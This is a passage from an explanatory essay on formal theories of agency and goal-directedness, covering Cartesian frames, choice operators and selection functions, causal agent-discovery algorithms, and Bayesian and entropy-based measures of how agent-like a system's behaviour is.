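Which rows count as duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. A function p from W to a coarser set V turns any frame over W into a frame over V by replacing each world w with p(w). Suppose we only care whether the person gets wet. Then nr becomes "wet" and the other three worlds become "dry". In C₂, "umbrella" and "umbrella only in rain" now both give (dry, dry), while "no umbrella" and "umbrella only in sun" both give (wet, dry). Once we delete the duplicates, the coarse versions of C₁ and C₂ are identical. Knowing the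 weather therefore gives the person no extra power over getting wet, although it still matters to someone who would rather not carry an umbrella in the sun.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about "small worlds". People make decisions using simplified descriptions, and the best act in a simple description might not be the best in a more detailed one. Coarsening defines exactly how the two descriptions relate, but it doesn't guarantee that the same act is best in both. That guarantee would require some account of which worlds are better.

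### Subagents

Many agents contain others. A sales department is part of a corporation, and a personal assistant may be part of the sales department but not of the finance department. Frames over the same W can overlap, so they can capture these relationships, which a single division into agent and environment cannot.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a subagent by treating the larger agent's choice as the result of a smaller interaction. Let D = (B, F, ⋆) be the frame of a team. Suppose that a member's option x and the teammates' option y together determine the team's option x ∘ y in B. The member then faces both the teammates and the outside world, and the result is

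(x ∘ y) ⋆ f.

A frame C is a subagent of D if it is equivalent to a frame that one can build in this way.

A subagent can arise when an agent gives up some of its options. For example, C₁'s agent is a subagent of C₂'s, because C₂'s agent, who knows the weather, would become C₁'s by committing to ignore it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road, a highway and a country road. If the driver rules out the country road in advance, the driver with two options left is a subagent of the driver with all three. They call this kind of subagent additive, because adding the lost options back restores the original agent.

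Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, which produces a multiplicative subagent. The person in C₂ makes two decisions, what to do in rain and what to do in sun. We can treat these as the decisions of two teammates and look at the frame of the one who decides for rain. This teammate can ensure that there is an umbrella if it rains, but controls nothing, because in sun the result depends entirely on the other teammate. The reverse operation, internalizing, moves a choice from the environment into the agent. For example, we internalize the choice of a runtime's retry rule when we stop treating the rule as part of a language model's environment and start treating the choice as the agent's own.

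Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these two kinds are enough to build every subagent. C is a subagent of D exactly when some intermediate frame is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. To get from D to C, D's agent first gives up the options that the team never produces, and then part of the remaining choice moves into the environment.

### Combining agents

Frames can also be combined into larger ones. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a mining robot and a drilling robot, either of which an AI supervisor can take over. In the sum of their frames, the supervisor chooses which robot to control and then what it does. In the product, something in the environment, such as a human operator, chooses the robot, so the supervisor needs a plan for each. If the robots' frames are (A, E, ·) and (B, F, ⋆), the sum has agent options A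 ⊔ B and environment options E × F, while the product has A × B and E ⊔ F. Here ⊔ combines two sets while keeping their members distinct, and × forms all pairs.

The product also gives a test for observation. A property is observable exactly when splitting a frame by that property and taking the product of the pieces returns an equivalent frame. Splitting C₁ by weather gives a frame for rain, with the cells ur and nr, and a frame for sun, with the cells us and ns. Each option in their product specifies an action for each kind of weather, which makes four options. This product is exactly C₂, which is not equivalent to C₁, so the weather is not observable in C₁. Splitting C₂ by weather and taking the product gives C₂ again, apart from duplicate options, so the weather is observable there.

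Control behaves less simply when frames are combined, because the agent of a sum can control something that neither original agent controls. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, claimed that, except for empty frames, the agent of a sum controls exactly what at least one of the original agents controls. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample using two worlds, x and y. The claim fails if every cell of one frame is x and every cell of the other is y. Neither agent then controls anything, but an agent that can choose which frame to be in controls whether x happens.

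Garrabrant represents two agents acting together with an operation called the tensor, which combines their frames into one. The combined frame's agent options are pairs (a, b), with one option from each agent. Each of its environment options specifies how each agent's environment responds to the other agent's choice, provided that both agents end up in the same world. Suppose two people each have a switch, and a lamp lights if either switch is on. In each person's own frame, the other person's switch belongs to the environment. The tensor of the two frames has two environment options. In one, the lamp lights if either person's switch is on. In the other, the lamp is lit whatever the two people do, as if a third switch were always on.

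The team's frame includes this extra option because each member's frame shows only that something in the environment can light the lamp, so the two frames together do not rule out a third person. A modeller who knows that nobody else is there can use a sub-tensor, which drops the extra option as long as each member's own frame stays the same up to equivalence. A team's frame can therefore contain information that its members' frames lack.

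Garrabrant and colleagues hope that these operations will help philosophers study whether rational individuals can form irrational groups. Because the group has its own frame and options, one could apply the same standard of rationality to it as to its members.

### What the framework leaves open

Cartesian frames settle some of the difficulties about boundaries. Two people who disagree about where an agent ends can each write down a frame over the same worlds, then check whether the frames are equivalent, whether a morphism connects them, and whether one agent is a subagent of the other. Frames also reverse the usual order of definition by starting with the available choices and deriving what the agent can observe. The sensorimotor loop starts with observations and defines policies in terms of them.

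The choices themselves are not derived in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the assumption that the agent can choose freely from a set of acts, and they cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". This assumption matters for the simple thermostat, which follows a single rule. A frame containing only what it actually does has one row, and an agent with one row controls nothing and trivially observes everything. To describe the thermostat as controlling the room's temperature, a modeller has to add rows for rules it does not follow, such as leaving the heater off. The planning thermostat compares heater settings before picking one, which could justify adding those rows, but that comparison is part of its architecture, which a frame does not represent.

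The framework also can't determine which side of a table is the agent, since swapping the sides always gives another valid frame. Garrabrant offers frames as a language for comparing divisions that someone has already made. This limitation would be a serious objection only if he offered them as a test for agency.

A more practical limitation is that Cartesian frames don't include probabilities. Suppose the person in the umbrella example sees a forecast that is right nine days out of ten. They can make their choice depend on the forecast but not on the rain, so rain counts as unobservable, just as it would without a forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities over environments as an open problem, and say that it would let them express claims about maximizing expected utility.

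Stuart Armstrong has since connected frames to what he calls generalised models, which include a function Q on combinations of an agent option a, an environment option d and a world w. His map from generalised models to Cartesian frames sets a ⋆ d = w when Q(a, d, w) is not zero. Every frame comes from at least one such model, but models that differ only in the non-zero values of Q become the same frame. Armstrong says his category-theoretic treatment does not yet handle improvements to Q well.

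Even with probabilities, a frame would list an agent's options without describing how the agent selects one. But each column e gives a map from options to outcomes, a ↦ a · e, and a choice operator takes such a map and returns an action.

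## Agency as choosing actions for their consequences

In the rain column of the Cartesian frame C₁, taking the umbrella leads to ur and leaving it leads to nr, and someone who dislikes getting wet would use this map to choose the umbrella. Garrabrant proposes in *(A → B) → A* that agency consists of this step. Let A be the set of available actions and B the set of possible consequences. Then A → B is the type of any function that takes an action and returns its consequence, and an agent has the type

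(A → B) → A.

A function of this type is a choice operator. Unlike a policy, it receives a whole consequence map as input, including the consequences of actions the agent never takes.

Garrabrant reads the arrows first as causes and then as functions. Read causally, the type means that an action happens because of what it leads to. A gardener waters the lawn because watering makes the grass green, and would stop if it had no effect. A rock that rolls into a stream makes a splash, but it would have rolled in even if the stream had been dry.

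The arrows can't be ordinary logical implications, though, as a comment under *(A → B) → A* shows. Suppose that some fact K, together with "A implies B", entails A. If the implication is true, then A follows from it and K. If the implication is false, A is still true, because in classical logic "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. K therefore entails A by itself, whatever the consequence B is.

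### Argmax and gradient descent

The most familiar choice operator is argmax, which takes a function from actions to numbers and returns an action with the highest number. If a shop makes a daily profit of £40 at a price of £1, £70 at £2 and £60 at £3, argmax returns £2. For consequences that aren't numbers, the choice operator needs a utility function to rank them. It also needs a rule for breaking ties, unless it returns the whole set of best actions, as in *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018).

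Garrabrant applies the type more loosely to gradient descent, a method that lowers the value of a function through many small changes to its input. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 3, a small change d in x changes f by about 6d. Gradient descent takes this map from small changes in x to small changes in f and returns a specific change in x, such as −0.6, which moves x to 2.4. Its type is roughly (change in A → change in B) → change in A. Another comment under the post extends the idea to natural selection, which spreads a mutation because of its effect on fitness.

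This looser version is too broad to define agency, because it also covers a rock on a hillside. Small changes in the rock's position lead to small changes in its height, and the slope pushes it downhill. The rock doesn't respond to anything further away, but this doesn't distinguish it from gradient descent, since both can get stuck in a shallow hollow even if a deep valley lies just beyond the rim.

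### The sixteen smallest choice operators

Even the strict version of the type doesn't guarantee a goal. Suppose the thermostat's room is at 1, so the actions are "on" and "off". Let the consequence be 1 if the next temperature is in the desired range and 0 otherwise. Each of the four possible consequence maps describes a situation the thermostat could be in.

| Situation | "On" leads to | "Off" leads to |
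|---|---|---|
| The heater works | 1 | 0 |
| The switch controls a cooler instead | 0 | 1 |
| The heater's fuse has blown | 0 | 0 |
| A neighbour's heating keeps the room warm | 1 | 1 |

A choice operator assigns "on" or "off" to each of the four maps, so there are 2⁴ = 16 operators. The setting makes no difference with a blown fuse or a warm neighbour, so a preference for one consequence can appear only when the heater works or the switch controls a cooler. Four operators assign "on" to the heater and "off" to the cooler, which produces 1 in both cases. Four do the reverse and produce 0 in both. The other eight assign the same setting to the heater and the cooler, regardless of its consequence.

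The simple thermostat is one of these eight, because at a stored reading of 1 it switches on no matter what it is connected to. The planning thermostat is one of the four that produce 1, provided its copy of the room's rule is up to date. The two devices behave identically in the original room but correspond to different choice operators.

The type itself can't supply a goal either. A commenter on Garrabrant's post points out that no general recipe could provide a choice operator for every A and B. If both sets were empty, there would still be one map from A to B, the empty one, but no action to return. Someone who knows of one available action but nothing about the consequences can write only the operator that always returns that action. To do better, they need to know what the consequences are and how to compare them.

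### Why choice operators lose information

The table's example has four maps but only two actions, so every operator returns the same action for at least two maps. In general, m actions and n consequences give nᵐ maps, so there are more maps than actions whenever n is at least 2. For example, ten actions and two consequences give 1,024 maps. Someone who sees only the chosen action therefore can't always work out which map led to it.

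Garrabrant gets the same result from Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which also covers infinite sets. Suppose a function s assigns a consequence map to each action and leaves no map out. Take any function g from B to B and define a new map d by

d(a) = g(s(a)(a)).

Here s(a)(a) is the consequence of a according to the map that s assigns to a. Since s leaves no map out, there must be an action c with s(c) = d. Setting a = c gives

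s(c)(c) = g(s(c)(c)),

so g leaves the consequence s(c)(c) unchanged. This argument works for every g, so s can exist only if every function from B to itself leaves some element unchanged. That is false if B has two or more elements, because g could send 0 to 1 and everything else to 0.

A choice operator that lost no information would return a different action for every map. We could then define such an s by assigning each of those actions back to its map and giving any unused actions an arbitrary map. Since no such s exists, every choice operator loses information.

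One commenter objects that the theorem shows too little, because argmax obviously returns the same action for many different functions. This seems right. The operator that always returns "on" loses the most information, so losing information is not a sign of agency. A goal depends on which differences between maps change the operator's output.

### Choice operators in games

Garrabrant wanted the arrows to lose information because of a problem with games. Let two players have actions A₁ and A₂ and utilities U₁ and U₂. Each action by player 1 gives player 2 a map A₂ → U₂, which player 2's choice operator turns into an action. That action gives player 1 a map A₁ → U₁, which player 1's operator turns into an action. The arrows form a cycle:

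A₁ → (A₂ → U₂) → A₂ → (A₁ → U₁) → A₁.

The cycle is consistent only if the action that comes out is the one that went in. Garrabrant argues that the arrows have to lose information or they could create a contradiction, but losing information isn't enough to prevent one. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if they match while player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1 shows heads, player 2's best reply is tails, and player 1's best reply to that is tails. Starting from tails leads back to heads. Both players use argmax, which loses information, but no pair of actions is consistent.

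The contradiction disappears if the players move in turn. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva developed a theory of such games that represents the players as choice operators, which they call selection functions. They also study quantifiers, which have the type (A → B) → B and return a consequence instead of an action. The *Bar Recursion Tutorial* (2026) gives argmax as an example of a selection function and max as an example of a quantifier. In the shop, argmax gives a price of £2 and max gives a profit of £70.

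Every choice operator k gives a quantifier, f ↦ f(k(f)), which returns the predicted consequence of the chosen action. The actual consequence may differ if the prediction f is wrong. Some quantifiers, such as the average, don't come from any choice operator. If one action leads to 0 and the other to 1, the average is 1/2, but neither action leads to 1/2.

To combine two players, let ε be the choice operator of the player who moves first, δ that of the player who moves second, and q(x, y) the outcome of moves x and y. *Non-deterministic and stochastic selection functions* (2025) gives the formula for their product:

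κ(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)),

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, κ(x))).

The function κ gives the second player's reply to every possible first move. The first player uses those replies to choose the move a, and the product returns the pair (a, κ(a)).

For example, one child cuts a cake of eight slices into two pieces, and another child chooses a piece. The cutter can make two pieces of four, or one of six and one of two. Let q be the number of slices left for the cutter. The cutter maximizes q and the chooser minimizes it, so ε is argmax and δ is argmin. The chooser would leave two slices after an uneven cut and four after an even one, so the cutter's map sends "uneven" to 2 and "even" to 4, and argmax returns "even". The cutter's choice depends on how the chooser would reply to each cut, and the actual reply comes afterwards, so there is no cycle.

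This is backward induction, which solves a game by starting from the last move. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) proves that the strategies it produces are optimal even when the moves available at each stage depend on earlier moves, and applies the result to tic-tac-toe. According to *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018), the product also works for some games with infinitely many moves if q is continuous, although game theory textbooks often claim that backward induction needs a last move.

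"Optimal" here means optimal by each player's own choice operator, which need not maximise anything. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* gives the example of an operator that takes a function from a set to itself and returns its fixed points, the elements the function leaves unchanged. A voter who wants to have backed the winner could use this operator to look for a candidate who would win if they got the voter's vote. If Green will win whatever the voter does, the voter picks Green. A ranking of winners couldn't explain this choice, because every vote leads to the same winner, but a ranking of votes and winners together could. A commenter on Garrabrant's post had asked whether any plausible choice operator did something other than rank consequences and search through actions, and this one does. *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search* (2014) describes selection functions as both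 a general form of search and a general notion of rationality.

Players who move simultaneously can avoid the contradiction by randomising. If both players in matching pennies toss a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extends his theorem to games in which selection functions replace argmax.

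### Telling a choice from a coincidence

A single action can't show whether a choice operator produced it. Suppose an investor can put in any amount from $0 to $1 and gets back twice as much. Investing $1 gives the largest net gain, and the investor invests $1. The investor may have worked this out from the payout rule, or may always invest $1 whatever the payout rule.

These explanations make different predictions only if the rule changes. If the payout becomes $2 regardless of the investment, an investor who works out the best amount from the new rule will invest nothing and keep the whole $2, while an investor with a fixed habit will still invest $1.

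A causal graph can represent this difference. Both explanations include an arrow from the investment A to the payout B. In the first explanation, the rule connecting A to B also affects A. There is no arrow from B to A, so no event causes itself. The investment depends on the investor's model of what each amount would pay out, and the actual payout comes later. This assumes the investor's model matches the real rule, because an investor who hadn't heard that the rule had changed would invest the same amount as before.

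*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on the same idea and proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, but Kenton and colleagues argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake it for an agent.

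### Mechanism variables and the mouse

To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable in a causal model. The mechanism variable specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

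The ordinary variables are the mouse's decision D, its position X and its utility U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The mechanism variables, which we can write M_D, M_X and M_U, are the mouse's decision rule, the value of p and the value of q. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. Changing either q to 0.1 or p to 0.25 swaps these two numbers, so a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. If an experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again.

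The discovery algorithm uses experiments like these to find agents:

1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanism variables, and change one while holding everything else fixed. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it.
2. Mark an arrow from M_W to M_V as "terminal" if M_V still responds to M_W when W can no longer affect other ordinary variables, but stops responding when V can no longer affect them.
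3. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from M_W to M_V, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the algorithm finds arrows to M_D from both M_X and M_U. The arrow from M_U is terminal because U has no effects on other variables to remove, and the mouse would have no reason to respond to a change in where the cheese is if its decision no longer affected its position. The arrow from M_X isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position had no effect on its chance of getting cheese. The algorithm therefore labels D as a decision and U as a utility, and treats X only as a means to the cheese.

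The arrow from M_U to M_D runs opposite to the ordinary arrows, which lead from the decision to the utility. Kenton and colleagues connect this to Garrabrant's later idea that agents are a way for the future to influence the past, through the agents' models of the future.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm labels every variable correctly if five assumptions hold. Two of them are that every agent maximises its expected utility after every intervention and that it breaks ties in a fixed order. The proof therefore shows that the algorithm can find ideal agents in a system where all the agents are ideal. It doesn't show that everything the algorithm labels as a decision belongs to an agent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can produce false positives under weaker assumptions.

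We can see this by running the algorithm on the sixteen choice operators. Let D be the heater setting and U the consequence, so that M_U is the consequence map and M_D is the setting that the operator returns. An operator then has a terminal arrow if it returns the same setting for the blown fuse as for the warm neighbour, and a different setting for at least one of the other maps. Six operators meet this condition:

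- two produce 1 whenever the actions differ;
- two produce 0 whenever the actions differ;
- two return one setting whenever the setting matters and the other whenever it doesn't.

The algorithm labels the last pair's settings as decisions, although the pair favours neither consequence. It also misses four operators that do favour a consequence, because they treat the blown fuse and the warm neighbour differently. The planning thermostat chooses "off" to save fuel when both settings would keep the room in range. If it chose "on" when neither setting would, it would be one of these four. The assumptions about expected utility and ties exclude all these cases, but an experimenter who had just found the device could not know in advance that the assumptions held.

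The algorithm can also miscount agents. For example, it treats a human and a robot that share a utility as one agent. Sharing a utility violates another of the five assumptions, that separate agents' decisions and utilities aren't connected in this way.

### The heater wired backwards

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a case like Levine's air conditioner, in which someone has altered a heater so that it cools the room. The simple thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't adapt to this change. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have made it switch on at temperature 2 and off at 0 and 1, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

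The same applies to programs that learn a policy from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. They don't generally count the finished policy as one, because it is frozen and won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* instead considers only the machine, regardless of how it came to exist.

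Because the test includes the process that created an object, two physically identical objects can get different results. If a plumber picks a rock to fit a pipe, the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The rock together with the plumber's choice therefore passes the test, while an identical rock that rolled into an identical pipe fails it.

In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to count a system plus its history as an agent. He prefers to call whatever passes the test a "consequentialist". Another commenter asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. A co-author replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision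 by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. They also suggest the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in their own right. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't.

This reply seems to concede most of Leventov's point. The word "inherits" makes it easy to forget that the simple thermostat itself doesn't adapt, so it is clearer to say that its designers do the adapting. The planning thermostat is an intermediate case, since it adapts only after someone else has corrected its copy of the room's rule.

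In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. If a heater started working backwards, redesigning an ordinary thermostat would take perhaps a few months, whereas an updated planning thermostat would change its plan at the next step.

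### Choosing the variables

Abel and colleagues note that the verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model contains the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each answer makes sense for its own model.

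The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward for each one. In a detailed model, these are two agents, with the actor pursuing high predictions and the critic pursuing accurate ones. A coarser model of the same program has one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton expects that this kind of simplification won't change whether a system contains any agency at all, but says he has no results to confirm this. *Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) later summarizes the algorithm as working "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

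Leaving variables out of a model can remove agency from it. MacDermott and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden.

Leventov raises a more basic difficulty with the mechanism variables. Nobody can observe a decision rule directly, and if nobody can intervene on it either, he argues, it exists only in the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues answer this for situations that repeat. If an experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares many times, a change to the ice that lasts for every trial is an intervention on a mechanism that the mouse can learn from. A change in only one trial is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and comes too late for the mouse to adapt. To measure the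 mouse's decision rule, the experimenter records its choices over many trials after it has finished learning.

This works for a mouse that learns slowly from experience. Leventov points out that it works less well for people, who can change their whole approach after hearing a single piece of news. Other people may expect this and plan accordingly, and then one event affects both decisions and decision rules within a single trial. To represent this, a modeller would need to add arrows from ordinary variables to mechanism variables, which the algorithm treats as an error.

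One author replies that the method's main value is conceptual, and that it helps to know what experiment would settle a question even if nobody can run it. The experiment is easy to run on a thermostat, because anyone with a screwdriver can swap the wires and watch what happens, but an observer who can't touch the wires has only the record of what the thermostat did.

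## Fitting agent models to observed behaviour

Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. An observer who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts its actions from its supposed beliefs and desires. Using the physical stance, the observer instead predicts them from the laws of physics and the system's construction. On this kind of view, an agent is a system that is predictable in a certain way, so a record of what a thermostat did is enough to classify it.

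*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Daniel Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "switch on when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room warm" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, the paper uses AlphaGo's policy network, which can pick strong moves in the board game Go without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

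### Scoring a family of models

A(Θ)-morphization generalises anthropomorphism, in which people model other things as humans with odd goals or abilities. The observer can start from any family of models A(Θ) that take inputs, give outputs and possibly keep an internal state. Each parameter value θ gives one model, A(θ), and using that model to predict a system X is an A(Θ)-morphization of X. The family is called an "architecture", but X's internal parts may be nothing like it.

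The Brier score measures how well the predictions fit. The observer squares the difference between each event's predicted probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then averages the squares over all events. Perfect predictions score 0, and a constant prediction of 1/2 scores 0.25.

In the four-step run described earlier, the thermostat's heater was on, on, off and on. One family of models contains the eight rules that assign "on" or "off" to each stored reading, and the rule "on at 0 and 1, off at 2" scores 0. Another family contains versions of the planning thermostat with different desired ranges, all of which choose "off" when both settings do equally well. A planner with the range {1, 2} also scores 0, while a planner with the range {0} predicts "off" every time and scores 0.75, which is worse than tossing a coin.

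A system behaves like an agent, according to a particular observer, if a family of models that the observer considers agent-like predicts it accurately. It behaves like a non-agent if a family that the observer considers non-agent-like predicts it accurately. Both can be true at once, as they are for the thermostat. People obey physics even as they pursue goals, and a rock's motion fits both the laws of physics and a model in which it wants to get as low as possible. People who argue about whether such things are "really" agents often assume that one good description rules out the other.

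This approach doesn't determine which families are agent-like or how low a score has to be, and some systems are harder to predict than others. It also doesn't distinguish the rule from the planner when both score 0. One way to choose between them is to prefer the simpler description.

### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues do this with Bayes' theorem. They define a device as a direct mapping from the history of inputs and outputs to a probability for each possible next output. An agent instead chooses its outputs to maximise a utility function, apart from occasional errors. The observer gives each device d a weight w_d and each utility function u a weight w_u, and uses the weights to average the predictions within each class. If x and y are the inputs and outputs so far,

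M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x) and M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x),

where π_u is the policy of an agent with utility function u. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives agents and devices a probability of 1/2 each. The probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

One choice of weight is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. For example, suppose that only one hypothesis in each class matters. The agent takes 5 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/32, and it gives each observed action a probability of 0.9. The device takes 1 bit, so its weight is 1/2, and it gives each action a probability of 0.5. After n actions, the odds in favour of the agent are

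(1/32 · 0.9ⁿ) / (1/2 · 0.5ⁿ) = 1.8ⁿ / 16.

After two actions, the agent model has a probability of only about 0.17, because the device model's simplicity still outweighs its poorer predictions. The agent model becomes more probable than the device model at the fifth action, and after ten actions its probability is about 0.96.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device reacts only to its own last move and to what is in front of it, which still allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Each agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and picks a best move with probability 1 − ε, and the method averages over ε. The table gives −ln of the probability that each class assigned to the whole path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

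| Path | Devices | Agents | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

If the two numbers differ by g, the odds are e^g to 1, so the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon outweighs the wasted steps.

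The method only compares two classes of explanation, so its result doesn't show whether both are poor. For the random path, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but predicting each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either class.

The result also depends on which agents the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Devices scored 64.49, while agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agents' score fell to 30.30 and the triangle looked like an agent.

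### How much the weights matter

If the agent in the worked example had a weight of 1/1,024 instead of 1/32, its probability after ten actions would be 0.41 instead of 0.96. After twenty actions, it would be above 0.99 even with the lower weight.

Other effects of the weights are permanent. If every computable rule counts as a device, some devices imitate agents. Such a device consists of a utility function and an interpreter, a program that works out the best action for any utility function it receives. If the interpreter takes c bits, the device's weight is 2^(−c) times the weight of the agent it imitates. M_d is therefore at least 2^(−c) · M_g, and the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2^c however long the observer watches.

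Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior, which also penalises hypotheses that take a long time to compute. This penalises a device that imitates an agent, because the device has to do all the planning itself. However, if the agent hypothesis is not penalised for planning time, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose reducing the agent's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ) to compensate. This seems reasonable, but it makes the answer depend partly on how heavily the observer penalises planning. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

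### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A probability of 0.96 measures how confident an observer should be that a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate measure of how closely the system's behaviour follows a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random.

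Knowing U isn't enough to make a prediction, because agents differ in competence. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy with the most entropy, or randomness, that reaches it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. If Π_U is the set of these policies, the score of a system with policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | o) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

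The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Before each decision the system observes o, and it then chooses among |D| options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each policy in Π_U chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β = 0 gives random choice and larger values give more reliable choices. The best predictor of this mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires e^(2β) = 4, or β = log 2. Its average log probability is

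0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

while a random guess gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Ten such choices would allow a score of 6.9, so scores from problems of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

Doubling all the utilities leaves MEG unchanged, because halving β cancels the effect. A system scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect. A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

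If the goal is unknown, the observer can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with both known and unknown utility functions in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without the wind blowing it off a cliff. They extended the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of the best policy for each size. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is usually weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When the algorithm could fit its own utility function, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than its actual goal.

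The discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues can give different answers for the same causal model depending on whether someone has labelled some of the variables as mechanisms. MEG avoids this problem, but unlike that algorithm, it measures only how well a goal predicts a system in the situations the system already encounters. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the environment.

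### Policies that are good for some reward

Calculating MEG may be infeasible in large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a cheaper measure. They compare two ways of generating a policy, which are to pick one at random, or to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is near-optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is

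G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy).

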